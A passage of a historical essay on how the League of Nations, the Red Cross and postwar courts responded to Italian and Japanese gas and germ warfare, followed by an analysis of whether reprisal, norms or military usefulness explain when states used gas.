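At least one of the army's leading gas experts knew about the experiments. Wolfgang Wirth, who wrote the official report on the Polish mines at Jaslo, told American interrogators in 1947 that he knew nothing about experiments in the camps. In 1951 he admitted to a German magistrate that in the autumn of 1939 he had gone to Sachsenhausen on orders, and that doctors there had shown him six to ten prisoners with wounds about the size of a palm.

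## What outside powers and courts did

Ethiopia and China could not retaliate with gas, so any punishment for the attacks on them had to come from other states or courts. Both governments asked for outside enforcement while they were fighting, and China asked again after Japan's defeat.

### Ethiopia's appeals to the League

Haile Selassie telegraphed the League of Nations on 30 December 1935, eight days after the first mustard-gas attack, and his government kept protesting through the spring. On 13 April 1936 it sent a list of attacked places, reprinted by Grip and Hart, with thirteen entries, three of them for Korem. The emperor's daughter also appealed to British women raising money for the wounded. In a telegram that Viscount Cecil read to the House of Lords on 30 March, recorded in Hansard, she wrote that her people had "no protection, no gas masks—nothing."

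The League passed the complaints to its Committee of Thirteen. The committee was also trying to bring Italy and Ethiopia to peace talks, so it had a reason not to antagonize Italy while it examined Italy's conduct. The table shows the committee's progress alongside events in the war. Most of the dates come from answers that Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, gave in the House of Commons on 30 March (Hansard, 1936) and 22 April (Hansard, 1936). The newspaper report *Geneva Committee* is the source for the appointment of the jurists.

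| Date in 1936 | What the League did | The war in Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March | The committee refers the complaints to Italy and decides to remind it of the Geneva Protocol | Ethiopia lists a gas attack at Irga Alem on 19–21 March |
| 8 April | The committee appoints jurists to study the alleged violations | Ethiopia lists four days of gas at Korem, 4–7 April |
| 20 April | The Council regrets that peace efforts have failed; Italy votes against the resolution | Italy has already destroyed the emperor's northern armies |
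| 11 May | The results of the inquiry are due | Badoglio has held Addis Ababa for six days |

The committee told the Italian government that Ethiopian atrocities, Italy's main excuse, could not justify gas. But when a member of parliament asked Eden on 22 April whether there was already enough evidence that Italy had used gas, he said that this "must be a matter of opinion." Another member asked whether the League's reports and resolutions were an adequate substitute for gas masks. Eden also refused to withdraw the British ambassador from Rome or to propose expelling Italy from the League.

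### What the Red Cross knew

Foreign doctors and ambulance crews were the best neutral witnesses to the gas attacks. The Spectator (1936) printed the account of a layman who had marched toward Makale with an ambulance unit. Most of the gas victims brought to his unit were women and children, many of whom arrived days after they were burned. The unit had no suitable medicines.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a private body in Geneva, had two delegates in Ethiopia, the lawyer Sidney Brown and the doctor Marcel Junod. On the evening of 18 March 1936, Junod saw an Italian aircraft spread an oily liquid that fell "like fine rain" and caused blisters a few hours later. *What did the Italians ever do for Ethiopia or Eritrea* (Plaut, 2014) reprints his description, which supports the disputed claim that Italy used spray planes, though Junod could have mistaken a bomb's droplets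 for spray.

The ICRC received a good deal of evidence that spring. According to *The cross in the crosshairs*, an ICRC article on its own archives, Junod described mustard gas on the plain of Korem in a report dated 24 March. The next day Brown sent Geneva 25 photographs taken after an Italian raid on the British field hospital, some showing mustard-gas injuries. On 23 March two ICRC members had listened to a Dr. Belau in a Geneva clinic. Grip and Hart cite him on the treatment of captured medical staff, whom the Italians sometimes forced to sign statements denying that Italy had used gas.

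In April the League's secretary-general and then the chairman of the Committee of Thirteen wrote to the ICRC, which refused to hand over its information. The ICRC argued that it had to stay neutral and that the League, a political organization, had taken sides by imposing sanctions on Italy. *Red Cross and League*, an article in the British weekly The Spectator, called the refusal "surprising and discreditable." It pointed out that the Red Cross could only publicize a breach of the laws of war, whereas the League had other powers.

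The ICRC had some reason to be cautious, since a relief organization that testifies against one side may lose its access to that side. But discretion had gained it very little from Italy. On 30 December 1935 Italian aircraft had bombed a Swedish field hospital at Melka Dida, in the south, killing 42 patients and staff. The bombs included 252 kilograms of mustard gas, and the pilots dropped leaflets signed by Graziani that presented the raid as punishment for the killing of an Italian airman. Max Huber, the ICRC's president, wrote Mussolini a very cautious letter asking for guarantees. Mussolini replied that such "accidents" could never be ruled out in war, and thirteen more attacks on Red Cross units followed.

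The Ethiopian Red Cross criticized this reply in a memorandum to Huber of 2 March, observing that Italy was promising to prevent accidental bombing "but not to stop intentional bombing." The Ethiopian delegation later sent the memorandum to every League member, and the text is in the League of Nations' *Communication from the Ethiopian Delegation Transmitting a Memorandum* (1936).

Huber took a delegation to Rome in late March. According to TIME's *Dew of Death*, Mussolini waved pictures of mutilated Italian road workers at him, and Huber had no chance to bring up gas. One of Huber's colleagues later recalled that he did mention gas, but a note in *Force versus law* points out that another colleague's account of the meeting leaves this out. The delegation went home satisfied.

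At an ICRC meeting on 3 July 1936, Odier, a member, asked how the committee could reconcile its duty of silence with the duty to speak for human conscience. Huber answered that the committee had kept silent because it did not know the truth. This is hard to accept, because Odier had been present when Belau gave evidence, and Junod's report and Brown's photographs had been in Geneva for months. Huber may have meant that the committee had not completed a formal inquiry, but the ICRC had done little to find out more. It dismissed Brown, who had accused it of passivity, in part because he had passed a confidential report to a friend. In December 1936 it published a report on the bombing of Red Cross units that gave Italy the benefit of the doubt in every case. Junod had let the Italians comment on the text before publication.

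The ICRC's silence probably did not change the outcome for Ethiopia. Britain had given the League its own reports of gas by 9 April, so governments that wanted to act had enough evidence. But the silence did help governments that preferred to wait for more. The ICRC later changed its policy. In 1967 it gathered substantial evidence of gas attacks in Yemen and publicly condemned them twice, although its staff had not witnessed any.

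### Sanctions, oil and the Suez Canal

The League was already imposing economic sanctions on Italy for going to war, but it added no penalty for using gas. Eden told the Commons that the League had responded to alleged violations of the laws of war with two reports and a resolution.

Eden said in April 1936 that the sanctions were having an "increasingly severe" effect, but they did not cover oil, which Italian aircraft and trucks needed. In the Lords debate on 30 March, the opposition's spokesman said that Italy was unusually vulnerable to sanctions because it had adequate supplies of only four of twenty-five primary products. Geoffrey Mander, an MP, told Eden the same day that an oil sanction would end the war.

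The United States was outside the League and could have undercut an oil embargo. But one member of parliament argued in a debate printed in Hansard that the American oil companies had been willing to cooperate with their government. He said the delay came from Europe, because the British government seemed to waver and Pierre Laval, the French leader, was too busy with domestic politics to go to Geneva and discuss oil.

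Italy sent its troops and munitions to East Africa through the Suez Canal, which stayed open to it throughout the war. On 29 April 1936, a member of the Commons told Eden that the canal's returns indicated shipments of poison gas or its ingredients, and asked what the government would do to stop them. Eden answered that British policy rested on collective action through the League, so Britain could not act alone (Hansard, 1936). In May, after Addis Ababa fell, the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, declined to set up a commission on keeping aggressors out of the canal in future (Hansard, 1936).

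Ethiopia had much more trouble getting weapons. The Ethiopian Red Cross complained in its memorandum to Huber that the arms-making countries had kept up an embargo on Ethiopia until after the invasion. It also claimed that one Italian ship had carried 400,000 dumdum bullets through the canal in December 1935, while Italy was accusing Ethiopia of using such bullets.

Britain and France, the strongest members of the League, hoped that Italy would be their ally against Germany. Grip and Hart say the League failed partly for this reason and partly because it decided by consensus. Baudendistel adds, in the introduction to his later book on the Red Cross in the war, that many governments had never meant to apply the League's rules strictly for Ethiopia. They had designed collective security to keep the peace in Europe, and they thought Ethiopia barely qualified for membership. Many Europeans also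 believed that Africans needed a European master.

Fear of being singled out also made Britain cautious. Lord Newton warned the Lords on 30 March that Italy already saw Britain as its principal enemy and would treat a separate protest as spite. He added that Britain also bombed villages in its empire. Lord Halifax, for the government, replied that British pilots there gave 24 hours' warning and that there had never been any question of dropping gas. But he agreed that Britain should act only with the rest of the League. This policy made it easy for each government to wait for the others to act.

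Haile Selassie addressed the League in person on 30 June 1936 and argued that its members had broken their own Covenant. Under Article 16, a member that went to war in breach of its promises had committed an act of war against all the others, but the other members had let Italy send its army through the Suez Canal. The League lifted the sanctions in July.

Cecil had warned in March that Italy's gas attacks would become a precedent for other wars unless the world repudiated and penalized them. The British government repudiated them but did not penalize them. In July the Earl of Plymouth told the Lords that Italy's use of gas in Abyssinia did not mean that governments could disregard the ban in a war "among the European Powers," according to a New Zealand newspaper report headlined *Gas Warfare*. His wording suggests he cared most about keeping the ban in force between Europeans, but he may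 have been answering his audience's worry, since British cities were then at risk of gas attack only in a European war.

### China's complaints during the war

China protested to the League of Nations in October 1937 that Japan had used mustard gas on its troops around Shanghai, and returned in 1938 with documents on further attacks. The League reminded its members that the civilized world had rejected chemical weapons, but no member came to China's defense. The League had little influence over Japan, because Japan had announced its departure in 1933 after members voted for it to withdraw from Manchuria.

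In 1942 the Chinese government told its allies that Japan had attacked four cities with plague and killed hundreds of people. British and American specialists in biological weapons dismissed the claim. They had some grounds for doubt, since plague occurs naturally in China and none of the doctors who treated the patients had seen the aircraft said to have spread it. But Chinese hospital staff had found what looked like plague bacteria in granules that fell on Jinhua, and the specialists do not seem to have followed this up. Roosevelt's warning to Japan in June 1942 was about gas.

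### How gas disappeared from the Tokyo trial

The Allies put 28 Japanese leaders on trial in Tokyo in May 1946, before judges from eleven countries. The Chinese prosecution saw a chance to revive its charges but had only two men, the prosecutor Xiang Zhejun and his assistant Henry Chiu. Joseph Keenan, the American chief prosecutor, therefore sent two American lawyers to China with Chiu for a month to collect evidence. Colonel Thomas Morrow investigated gas, and David Nelson Sutton investigated germ warfare.

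Morrow came back with evidence that a court could have used. A deputy director of the Chinese army's medical corps had seen 30 or 40 soldiers at Yichang with burns around the eyes, armpits and crotch. A gas-defense officer who had been at the scene as a photographer could describe soldiers burned by blister gas. A brigadier general still had the notebook with his analysis of Japanese howitzer shells filled with hydrogen cyanide. The director of a munitions museum near Chongqing could testify about blister-gas bombs and shells recovered from battlefields.

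On 13 May 1946, Morrow and another prosecutor, Kenneth Parkinson, submitted a draft brief that accused Japan of "the outlawed use of poison gas." It listed 1,312 gas attacks and 26,968 casualties, including 2,086 deaths. The casualty total is probably a copying error for 36,968, the Nationalist government's figure for the same number of attacks. The historian Yuki Tanaka later found Chinese army records of at least 2,000 dead and 35,000 injured, which also add up to about 37,000.

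Eleven days later, the final version omitted almost all of this, including the accusation of outlawed use and the eyewitnesses, medical records, photographs and recovered munitions. It kept the casualty figures and a statement that Japan had manufactured various gases. The lawyers also decided not to submit as evidence the complaint China had made to the League in 1937.

Before the brief was revised, Morrow had learned what Tojo and Hata told Lieutenant Colonel Beebe of the US Chemical Warfare Service. The revised version included three reasons for not "over-emphasizing" gas, based partly on their answers. One was that Japan had used gas only in emergencies, and mostly irritants instead of blister agents. Most of the gas was irritant, but Japanese troops had used it routinely at Wuhan, and Morrow had witnesses to blister burns at Yichang.

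The lawyers also wrote that gas had caused a very small share of China's 3.8 million casualties. This was true, since even the higher Nationalist figure comes to about 1 percent, but it does not affect whether the attacks were lawful. Finally, they noted that Tojo and Hata had mentioned American police using gas in labor disputes, and that Tojo had asked about the atomic bomb. A gas charge would have given the defense a chance to raise Hiroshima and Nagasaki. This looks like their most serious worry, because it threatened the reputation of the country running the trial.

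None of these reasons concerned the fact that Japan was not a party to the Geneva Protocol, although the defense would surely have raised it. The prosecutors could have relied on the Hague rules against poison, which Japan had ratified.

The Chemical Warfare Service had its own interest in dropping the charge because it wanted to keep developing gas weapons after the war, and a conviction for using them would have made this harder to defend. After the brief was revised, the head of its Tokyo office controlled what further evidence on Japanese gas reached the prosecutors. Tanaka suggested in 1988 that the United States may also have wanted to keep Japanese research for its own use. He noted that Morrow "was summoned home abruptly" early in the trial, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Alleges Chemical Arms Atrocities by Japan in WWII*. The American trade of immunity for germ warfare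 data is well documented, but a similar trade for gas data remains Tanaka's conjecture.

In November 1948 the Tokyo tribunal sentenced seven defendants, including Tojo, to death, and Hata to life imprisonment. The prosecutors had not asked it to punish either man for using gas.

### Immunity for Ishii's group

Sutton found much less than Morrow. He interviewed doctors who had reported on the plague outbreaks, but no one had taken statements from victims at the time, and he had no mandate to investigate in the field. He concluded in April 1946 that the evidence was "not sufficient to justify the charge of bacteria warfare."

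American officers were already interviewing the men in Japan who could have filled the gaps. Sutton and Morrow knew from a February report in the US military newspaper *Stars and Stripes* that a Chemical Warfare Service officer was interviewing Ishii and a dozen of his former staff. Morrow had heard that the interviews were for intelligence purposes only. By that summer General Charles Willoughby, the head of American military intelligence in Tokyo, controlled every interrogation of witnesses for the trial. He later enlisted leading prosecutors to help protect Ishii and about two dozen of his scientists.

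The Americans wanted the results of Japan's experiments on living people and feared that the Soviet Union would get them (Cathcart, *Against Invisible Enemies*, 2009). General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation of Japan, thought that getting the data and keeping it from the Soviets justified protecting Ishii from prosecution. Ishii's group therefore benefited from its experiments, because it could trade the data. Many of the unit's senior officials later became prominent in the Japanese drug industry, according to TIME's *Black Death* (2002).

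China could do little about this. In 1946 the Nationalist government tried fourteen Japanese servicemen connected with germ-warfare units and sent the indictments to Tokyo, where they had no effect. Its leader, Chiang Kai-shek, never called for Ishii's prosecution. Cathcart thinks Chiang must have known about Ishii but depended too heavily on American aid to press for his prosecution while losing a civil war.

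### Khabarovsk, 1949

The Soviet Union had captured members of Unit 731 in Manchuria and interrogated them for about four years. In the last week of December 1949 it put twelve Japanese on trial in Khabarovsk, in the Russian Far East, for preparing and using biological weapons. All pleaded guilty. The court gave them sentences of up to 25 years, which were fairly light by Soviet standards. The Soviet Union released most of them in 1956 as it restored relations with Japan.

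The trial was partly propaganda. Prosecutors repeatedly blamed Ishii and Emperor Hirohito, whom the Americans were protecting, but indicted neither. Mao Zedong was in Moscow negotiating an alliance at the time, and Cathcart finds no sign in the Chinese foreign ministry's archive that the Soviets had told the Chinese government about the trial in advance. The Chinese press then had to catch up with a Soviet campaign about crimes committed mainly in China.

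Many people in the West dismissed the proceedings for these reasons. A trial that lasted less than a week and produced twelve guilty pleas deserves suspicion, but later Japanese documents confirmed that the attacks happened. The Soviet prosecutors were largely right about the crimes, even though their government also used the trial against the United States.

### What happened to the Italian commanders

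No international court tried an Italian for using gas in Ethiopia, although the Ethiopian government submitted a file to the United Nations War Crimes Commission. Badoglio, who had ordered the gas attacks in the north, became prime minister of Italy in July 1943 after the king dismissed Mussolini. He agreed an armistice with the Allies that September, and by then he was useful to the countries that might have prosecuted him. Italian partisans shot Mussolini in April 1945.

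Graziani stayed loyal to Mussolini and served as defense minister in the government that Germany set up for Mussolini in northern Italy. In 1950 an Italian military court sentenced him to nineteen years for collaborating with the Germans, but he was free within months. The court did not try him for anything he had done in Africa.

### Later admissions and lawsuits

Italy officially acknowledged in 1996 that it had used gas in Ethiopia. By then it was too late to punish Badoglio and Graziani, who had given the orders and had been dead for about forty years.

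180 Chinese plaintiffs sued the Japanese government over the plague attacks of 1940 and 1941, each asking for about $84,000. The government had long said it had no evidence of such crimes, but on 27 August 2002 Judge Koji Iwata of the Tokyo District Court found that the army had used biological weapons as part of its war plans, on orders from its central command. He still refused compensation, because he found no rule of international law that allowed individuals to sue a state for war damages. About 300 people protested in Changde with banners demanding an admission and payment.

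Japan faces a more concrete obligation over the gas shells its army left behind. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires states to declare and destroy chemical weapons they abandoned on another country's territory after 1 January 1925. TIME reported in 2002 that there might be as many as two million such munitions in China. By then, Japan had promised to remove them, and people injured by the shells long after the war had sued in Tokyo.

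Records are still appearing, including the Sone plant's papers and the Hailar branch's service records, both made public in 2026. Service records can identify members of the germ-warfare units, but anyone who was an adult in 1945 would now be about a hundred years old.

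## How far reprisal, norms and military usefulness explain the pattern

Italy and Japan faced few consequences abroad for using gas, yet the great powers refrained from using it on one another. Fear of retaliation in kind could explain that contrast, as could a norm that protected some peoples better than others, or the fact that gas works best on people without masks. These explanations are hard to separate because they predict nearly the same behavior in the best-documented cases.

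### A simple condition

Suppose that a state uses gas when

G > pL + T + N

G is the military gain from using gas, p is the chance that the enemy retaliates in kind, and L is the loss if it does. T covers penalties from third parties, such as sanctions, and N covers the drawbacks of breaking a norm, including the attacker's own scruples. The condition is only an illustration, with invented numbers in arbitrary units, and no government is known to have calculated this way.

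| Explanation | Opponent | G | pL | T | N | Total cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | Peer with gas | 10 | 18 | 1 | 3 | 22 | No gas |
| Fear of retaliation | Defenseless party | 10 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Gas |
| Conditional norm | Peer | 10 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 13 | No gas |
| Conditional norm | Weak party | 10 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Gas |
| Military usefulness | Protected troops | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | No gas |
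| Military usefulness | Unprotected troops | 10 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Gas |

For example, pL is 18 if there is a 60 percent chance of a loss of 30. A conditional norm is one that people feel protects only some opponents, such as states they regard as civilized, so N is 12 for a peer and 3 for a weak party.

All three explanations predict that states would use gas against weak opponents and refrain against peers. The values for the weak opponent are also the same in all three, and they include some reluctance on the attacker's part. An attack on a defenseless party therefore shows that the gain outweighed the norm in that case, not that the attacker or everyone else lacked a norm. With G at 10, T at 1 and no risk of retaliation, the state attacks whenever N is below 9, so a norm worth 8 would protect the victims no more than a norm worth 0.

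Restraint toward an opponent that can retaliate in kind is even weaker evidence about the norm. If the expected loss from retaliation is 18 and the gain from attacking is 10, the state holds back even when N is zero.

Third-party enforcement could also produce this pattern. Suppose outsiders would impose a penalty of 8 for gassing a European army and 1 for gassing an African one, and N is 3 in both cases. Adding N to the penalty gives 11 for the European army and 4 for the African one. The attacker then spares the Europeans even though it doesn't fear retaliation with gas and has no higher regard for them.

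The terms also affect one another. The norm can lower G, for example. A government that expects public revulsion may buy few gas shells, and years later its generals may find that gas would gain them little because they have so few. Good masks lower both the gain from an attack and the loss from retaliation. Separating the explanations requires cases where one term changed a lot while the others stayed roughly the same.

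### One army, two policies

From December 1941 the Japanese high command allowed the use of gas against Chinese troops but not American ones. A general Japanese attitude to gas cannot explain this difference. The recall of gas munitions in 1944 suggests that fear of retaliation mattered independently of the quality of American masks, but it does not rule out a norm against gas that applied only under certain conditions.

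The 1946 interrogations also do not rule out a belief that gas was acceptable against Chinese but wrong against Americans. Tojo and Hata would hardly have admitted to it when they were about to face a court that included a Chinese judge.

Japanese officers in China could use irritants at their own discretion for much of the war, but they needed approval from Tokyo to use blister agents, and Tokyo is not known to have given it before May 1939. Blister agents did more lasting harm to the enemy. China could not retaliate for either, so pL was close to zero for both, and fear of Chinese retaliation cannot explain why the army treated blister agents more cautiously.

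The extra caution may have come from fear of international repercussions, which had at first led the Army Ministry to forbid lethal gas. A norm against lethal gas may also have played a part, since Japanese officers evidently found irritants easier to justify. The reason may also have been practical, because mustard gas stays on the ground and an army that means to advance may not want its men spreading it without permission. The comparison shows only that something other than the risk of retaliation influenced the orders.

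### Italy's delay

Mussolini authorized gas on 27 October 1935, but the first mustard-gas attack came on 22 December. Between those dates, Ethiopia acquired no gas and hardly any masks, but its offensive began to drive Italian troops back. The gain from using gas (G) therefore rose, while the expected loss from reprisal (pL) stayed at zero.

The delay may show that Italy had some reason not to use gas. If T and N had both been zero, any military gain would have been enough for Italy to use it, and Graziani already wanted to in September. Suppose gas was worth 3 to Italy while its army was advancing and 10 once the army was in trouble. If T and N added up to 4, Italy would hold off at first and use gas once its army was in trouble, which is what it did.

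A simpler explanation is that gas was useless in October because it would have contaminated roads that Italian troops were about to use. Mussolini's description of gas in October as a last resort counts somewhat against this, since a leader who saw no drawback to using a weapon would not need to save it. His pauses during foreign protests suggest that T accounted for much of the drawback, though they do not show that he had any moral scruples.

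Reluctance to use gas was probably not fixed. Italian officers used gas at Zeret in 1939 under much less pressure than in 1935, and Japanese commanders who had found gas demeaning soon used it routinely. Both armies seem to have become less reluctant by using gas, though they may also have learned how well it worked. In Italy's case, the threat of reprisal had also fallen because fewer foreigners were watching.

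### Secrecy and denial

Italy and Japan both hid or denied much of their gas warfare, which suggests that both governments expected others to object to it.

In *Chemical Weapons and the Hierarchy of Victims*, Horschig and Tezcür (2021) object to the analyst Luke O'Brien's argument that secretive, limited use is a sign of the norm's force, because it does not explain why other governments did so little once they knew. The political scientist Richard Price also thinks that a norm can survive being broken. Writing about Syria in 2013, he argued that this depends on how violators justify themselves and how others respond. On this view, a government that denies using gas helps to confirm that gas is unacceptable.

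But a denial is mainly evidence of what the speaker thinks the audience believes. Mussolini could have lied to avoid an oil embargo without feeling any guilt. His secrecy is good evidence that foreign governments and publics held a norm against gas, and that he thought breaking it might lead to penalties. It is much weaker evidence that he felt bound by the norm himself.

Mussolini's concealment of chemical attacks from the Italian public is slightly stronger evidence that norms mattered, since Italians could not impose sanctions. He may have expected them to disapprove, but he may equally have feared that foreign correspondents would read about the attacks in Italian newspapers. Japan also had ordinary military reasons for secrecy.

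Secrecy can lower p as well as T, as it may have done for Ishii's unit at Nomonhan.

### Weak opponents that escaped gas

Soviet restraint in Finland suggests that an opponent's inability to retaliate in kind is not enough to prompt a gas attack. Either the cold made gas of little military use, or the threat of reprisal and the norms against gas outweighed its usefulness.

Price and Tannenwald argue that deterrence alone cannot explain non-use, using a longer list of such wars that includes the Korean War, the French war in Indochina, the Vietnam War and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Some of their examples are weaker, including Japan in 1945 and Spain, because the side that held back still had some reason to fear retaliation. North Korea's allies included the Soviet Union, which had chemical weapons. Price points out in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995) that the United States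 used riot-control agents and defoliants in Vietnam but insisted that this was not chemical warfare. The Japanese generals had made much the same distinction in 1946.

The later wars also fit poorly with a strictly conditional norm. A ban that protected only Europeans and Americans would not explain why the United States did not use lethal gas in Vietnam. Perhaps the norm widened after 1945. Using gas may also have become more damaging diplomatically, because the superpowers were competing for support in Asia and Africa and had more to lose from an outcry there than Italy had in 1936.

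Price and Tannenwald consider nuclear weapons an important parallel. The United States had a virtual monopoly on them for about ten years after 1945, but used none in the crises over Berlin, Korea and Dien Bien Phu, even though its opponents could barely retaliate in kind, if at all. Price and Tannenwald acknowledge that moral concern was only one of several reasons for this restraint, along with a shortage of bombs, doubts about their effectiveness and the opinion of allies.

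### Weakness and lack of protection

Ethiopia and China had several disadvantages at once, so it is hard to say which disadvantage exposed their people to gas. The entries for how the attacker saw its opponent are the least certain. Horschig and Tezcür note that Japan's leaders openly regarded the peoples of the Asian mainland as inferior, but this does not establish what any particular commander thought.

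| Opponent | Own gas | Protection | Attacker's view of it | Gas attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | None | Almost none | "Uncivilized" | Systematic |
| China | None | Few masks, mostly poor | Inferior, to many leaders | Systematic |
| United States in the Pacific | Large industry, small local stocks | Good | Major industrial power | Two small ones, unauthorized |
| Finland | None known | Unclear | European state | None reported |

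The ideal test would be an army with excellent masks but no gas of its own. If fear of retaliation restrains attackers, such an army would still be in danger whenever gas offered some gain. If attackers decide by military usefulness, its masks would mostly keep it safe. An army with plenty of gas and no masks would provide the opposite test. No clear example of either exists between 1935 and 1945.

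Gas and masks both take money, chemists and factories to make, so a country that lacks one will often lack the other. Masks are easier to buy, however, and an ally can supply them without starting a gas war. Chinese protection improved after 1941, but the danger to Japanese cities grew in the same years, so the effects of protection and of the threat of retaliation cannot be separated there either.

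De Bono's papers and the Japanese manual of 1939 were about the victims' poor protection, which is some evidence that military usefulness explains the pattern. But planners write less about the absence of a threat of reprisal than about an enemy's poor protection, even if that absence matters more to their decision. The Japanese army did investigate the danger of a Chinese gas attack before dismissing it.

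Gas attacks may have required both a military use for gas and an enemy unable to retaliate in kind. An army is unlikely to use gas that will not work, and it will hesitate to use gas that works if the enemy can gas its cities in return. On this view, the Ethiopians and Chinese were in danger because gas was useful against them and they could not retaliate. If either condition had been absent, many of them might have been spared.

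### Fear and unpreparedness

Most historians of the Second World War combine several causes to explain restraint in the use of gas. Price and Tannenwald find near agreement in the literature on three: the two sides threatened each other with retaliation in kind, governments and publics abhorred gas, and the armed forces were not ready to use it. The historians most closely associated with the explanations based on deterrence and unpreparedness are Frederic Brown, who wrote a 1968 book on restraints in chemical warfare, and John Ellis van Courtland Moon, who wrote articles in the 1980s and 1990s.

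A commander who is unprepared for gas warfare has practical reasons not to start it. Gas shells have to be near the front, and each one takes the place of an ordinary shell in a ship or truck. His men need masks, training and a way to clean contaminated equipment. Without these, starting a gas war may hurt his army more than the enemy's, at least for the first few weeks. This was roughly the Americans' position in the Pacific.

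The explanation fits Italy and Japan much less well, as both prepared for gas warfare before they used it. Ratifying the Geneva Protocol evidently did not stop Italy's air force from preparing.

Price and Tannenwald raise a different objection, that unpreparedness itself needs explaining. Armies that expected to use gas would have bought it, trained with it and built it into their plans. They argue that legal and moral opposition prevented these preparations, so the norm had its effect years before any general had to decide whether to use gas. They add that the scholars who stress unpreparedness largely accept this.

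Price offers some direct evidence from Germany, citing two specialists, Hans Fischer and a Dr. Wirth, to support the view that legal restraints helped keep gas a low priority for resources. If this is Wolfgang Wirth, who at first denied knowing about the mustard-gas experiments in the camps, his account of German respect for the law needs corroboration. Price also mentions the political scientist Jeffrey Legro, who attributes the lack of preparation mainly to organizational culture, meaning the habits and preferred methods of each armed service. For example, an air force that believes in high explosives may neglect gas without having any moral view of it.

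### The taboo

Deterrence theory has trouble explaining why gas in particular frightened governments so much. Incendiary raids and submarine attacks on civilian shipping also invited retaliation and killed people horribly, but states used them anyway. Price and Tannenwald conclude that fear of retaliation did restrain governments, but only because treaties and political argument had already created a taboo that set gas apart as a weapon a state might decline to use.

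They also think the taboo owed much to chance. Delegates at The Hague in 1899 agreed to ban gas shells, which did not yet exist, because they thought the ban hardly mattered. After the First World War the chemical industry wanted tariffs and the gas services wanted to survive, so both exaggerated what gas would do in the next war. Their campaign instead strengthened demands for a ban. At the Washington conference of 1921–1922 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete prohibition, although his experts had advised restricting only attacks on cities and other noncombatant targets. Delegates accepted it partly because it seemed only to repeat earlier promises.

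If this history is right, the exaggeration raised two terms of the condition. People who believed that a few aircraft could wipe out a city would find gas more repugnant and expect a larger loss from retaliation. The norm and the fear would then have a common source, and it may not be possible to separate their effects on Britain or Germany.

Deterrence can plausibly explain why governments that bombed each other with other weapons still withheld gas. A rule against any use of gas is easy to recognise and keep, whatever anyone thinks of its morality. Once a state has used some gas, its enemy cannot tell where it will stop. Two governments could therefore both find the rule convenient without feeling any special horror of gas. Even governments already under bombardment had reason to avoid gas, because it would have added to the damage from explosives and fire.

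Another objection is that the Allies may have been less restrained than the word "taboo" implies. *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo*, published by E-International Relations, quotes the historian Ulf Schmidt, who thinks scholars have not fully acknowledged how close Allied forces came to full-scale chemical warfare. If they did come close, that would be evidence against a norm so strong that leaders hardly considered gas, though a weaker norm could still have helped stop them.

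The strength of the taboo today doesn't show how strong it was during the Second World War, because non-use in that war later became an argument for the taboo. Price describes a US Senate hearing at which someone remarked that chemical weapons must be reprehensible, since even Hitler had not used them. The remark left out the gas chambers, and nobody in the room knew why Germany had held back. In this way, restraint that began in fear could become a moral tradition.

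Violators still tried to defend gas as humane, at least for gases they could describe as mild. In 1936 Mussolini wanted his delegate to say that Italy's gas disabled men only briefly, and in 1946 Tojo compared irritants to police gas. This evidence does not fit one part of the taboo argument. Price and Tannenwald say that Italy, like Iraq in the 1980s, never tried to defend gas as a humane weapon, and they see this as a sign that the idea was becoming unacceptable.

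### The "civilized" boundary

The Hague Declaration bound its parties only toward one another, and those parties were the states that saw themselves as the civilized world. Price and Tannenwald argue that the taboo on gas kept this distinction, making gas harder to use between industrial powers and easier to use elsewhere. They quote Italy's statement that Ethiopia had shown itself unworthy of "the rank of a civilized nation." In 1988 Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told critics of Iraqi gas attacks that they lived on a civilized continent and so saw the matter differently.

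Italy's statement is ambiguous evidence because Italy formally defended its gas attacks to the League as reprisals, rather than by claiming that the ban did not protect Ethiopians.

An American example is similarly ambiguous. During the Senate's debate on the Geneva Protocol, David Reed complained that the treaty would stop the United States from using gas on "the next savage race" it fought. Reed clearly thought of gas as a weapon for colonial wars, but he objected to the treaty because he assumed it would protect the enemy in those wars. He also claimed that gas would be gentler on them than bayonets and shrapnel.

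Horschig and Tezcür find the same boundary in how outsiders respond. They note that Western governments expelled dozens of Russian diplomats after Russian agents used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, but that there was no investigation after Amnesty International reported gas attacks by the Sudanese government in Darfur in 2016. In the longer academic article on which they based their essay, they use archives from colonial wars and Middle Eastern civil wars to argue that the norm has always depended on a hierarchy of victims.

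A hierarchy of victims could affect N, by making attackers less reluctant to attack some peoples, or T, by making outsiders care less about punishing those attacks. In the second case, even an attacker with no prejudice could take advantage of this. Most of Horschig and Tezcür's evidence concerns outsiders, as does the Earl of Plymouth's assurance in July 1936 about wars between European powers.

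Penalties can be low for reasons other than contempt for the victims. Fear of Germany also discouraged Britain from punishing Italy and from supporting gas attacks on Japan. As Horschig and Tezcür acknowledge, some of the evidence from Darfur was weak, and Salisbury was an attack on the territory of a NATO member. Many Europeans did think that Ethiopians mattered less, but it is much harder to show that they would otherwise have enforced the ban against Italy.

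### The statistical dispute

In 2019 Damir Kovačević, Afrimadona and Martin Claar tested norms and deterrence as explanations for the non-use of chemical weapons in the interstate wars of the twentieth century. Each observation was one state fighting another in a particular year, so a war between two states gave two observations a year. They took their data on violations from James Morrow and Hyeran Jo's dataset on the laws of war, and used factor analysis to combine several related measures into a few underlying ones. They found that, among states able to use chemical weapons, norms explained non-use better than deterrence did. They acknowledged that their measures of the norm's strength were experimental.

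Allison and Herzog's *Gas, Norms, and Statistics* (2020) found that the three had misdescribed their data as 222 cases of chemical weapons use. The dataset contains 222 pairings of warring states, which Morrow and Jo had checked for chemical or biological violations. They found none in 173 pairings, and only 29 met the threshold for a serious violation.

Allison and Herzog checked each of the 29 cases and found that six were not confirmed uses of chemical weapons. One was Ethiopia's use of dumdum bullets in 1935, so the dataset counted Ethiopia as a violator even though it was the victim of Italy's gas attacks. Another was Japan's biological attack at Nomonhan. A third was a German gas attack on Soviet forces in 1945 that, according to the dataset's own source, never happened.

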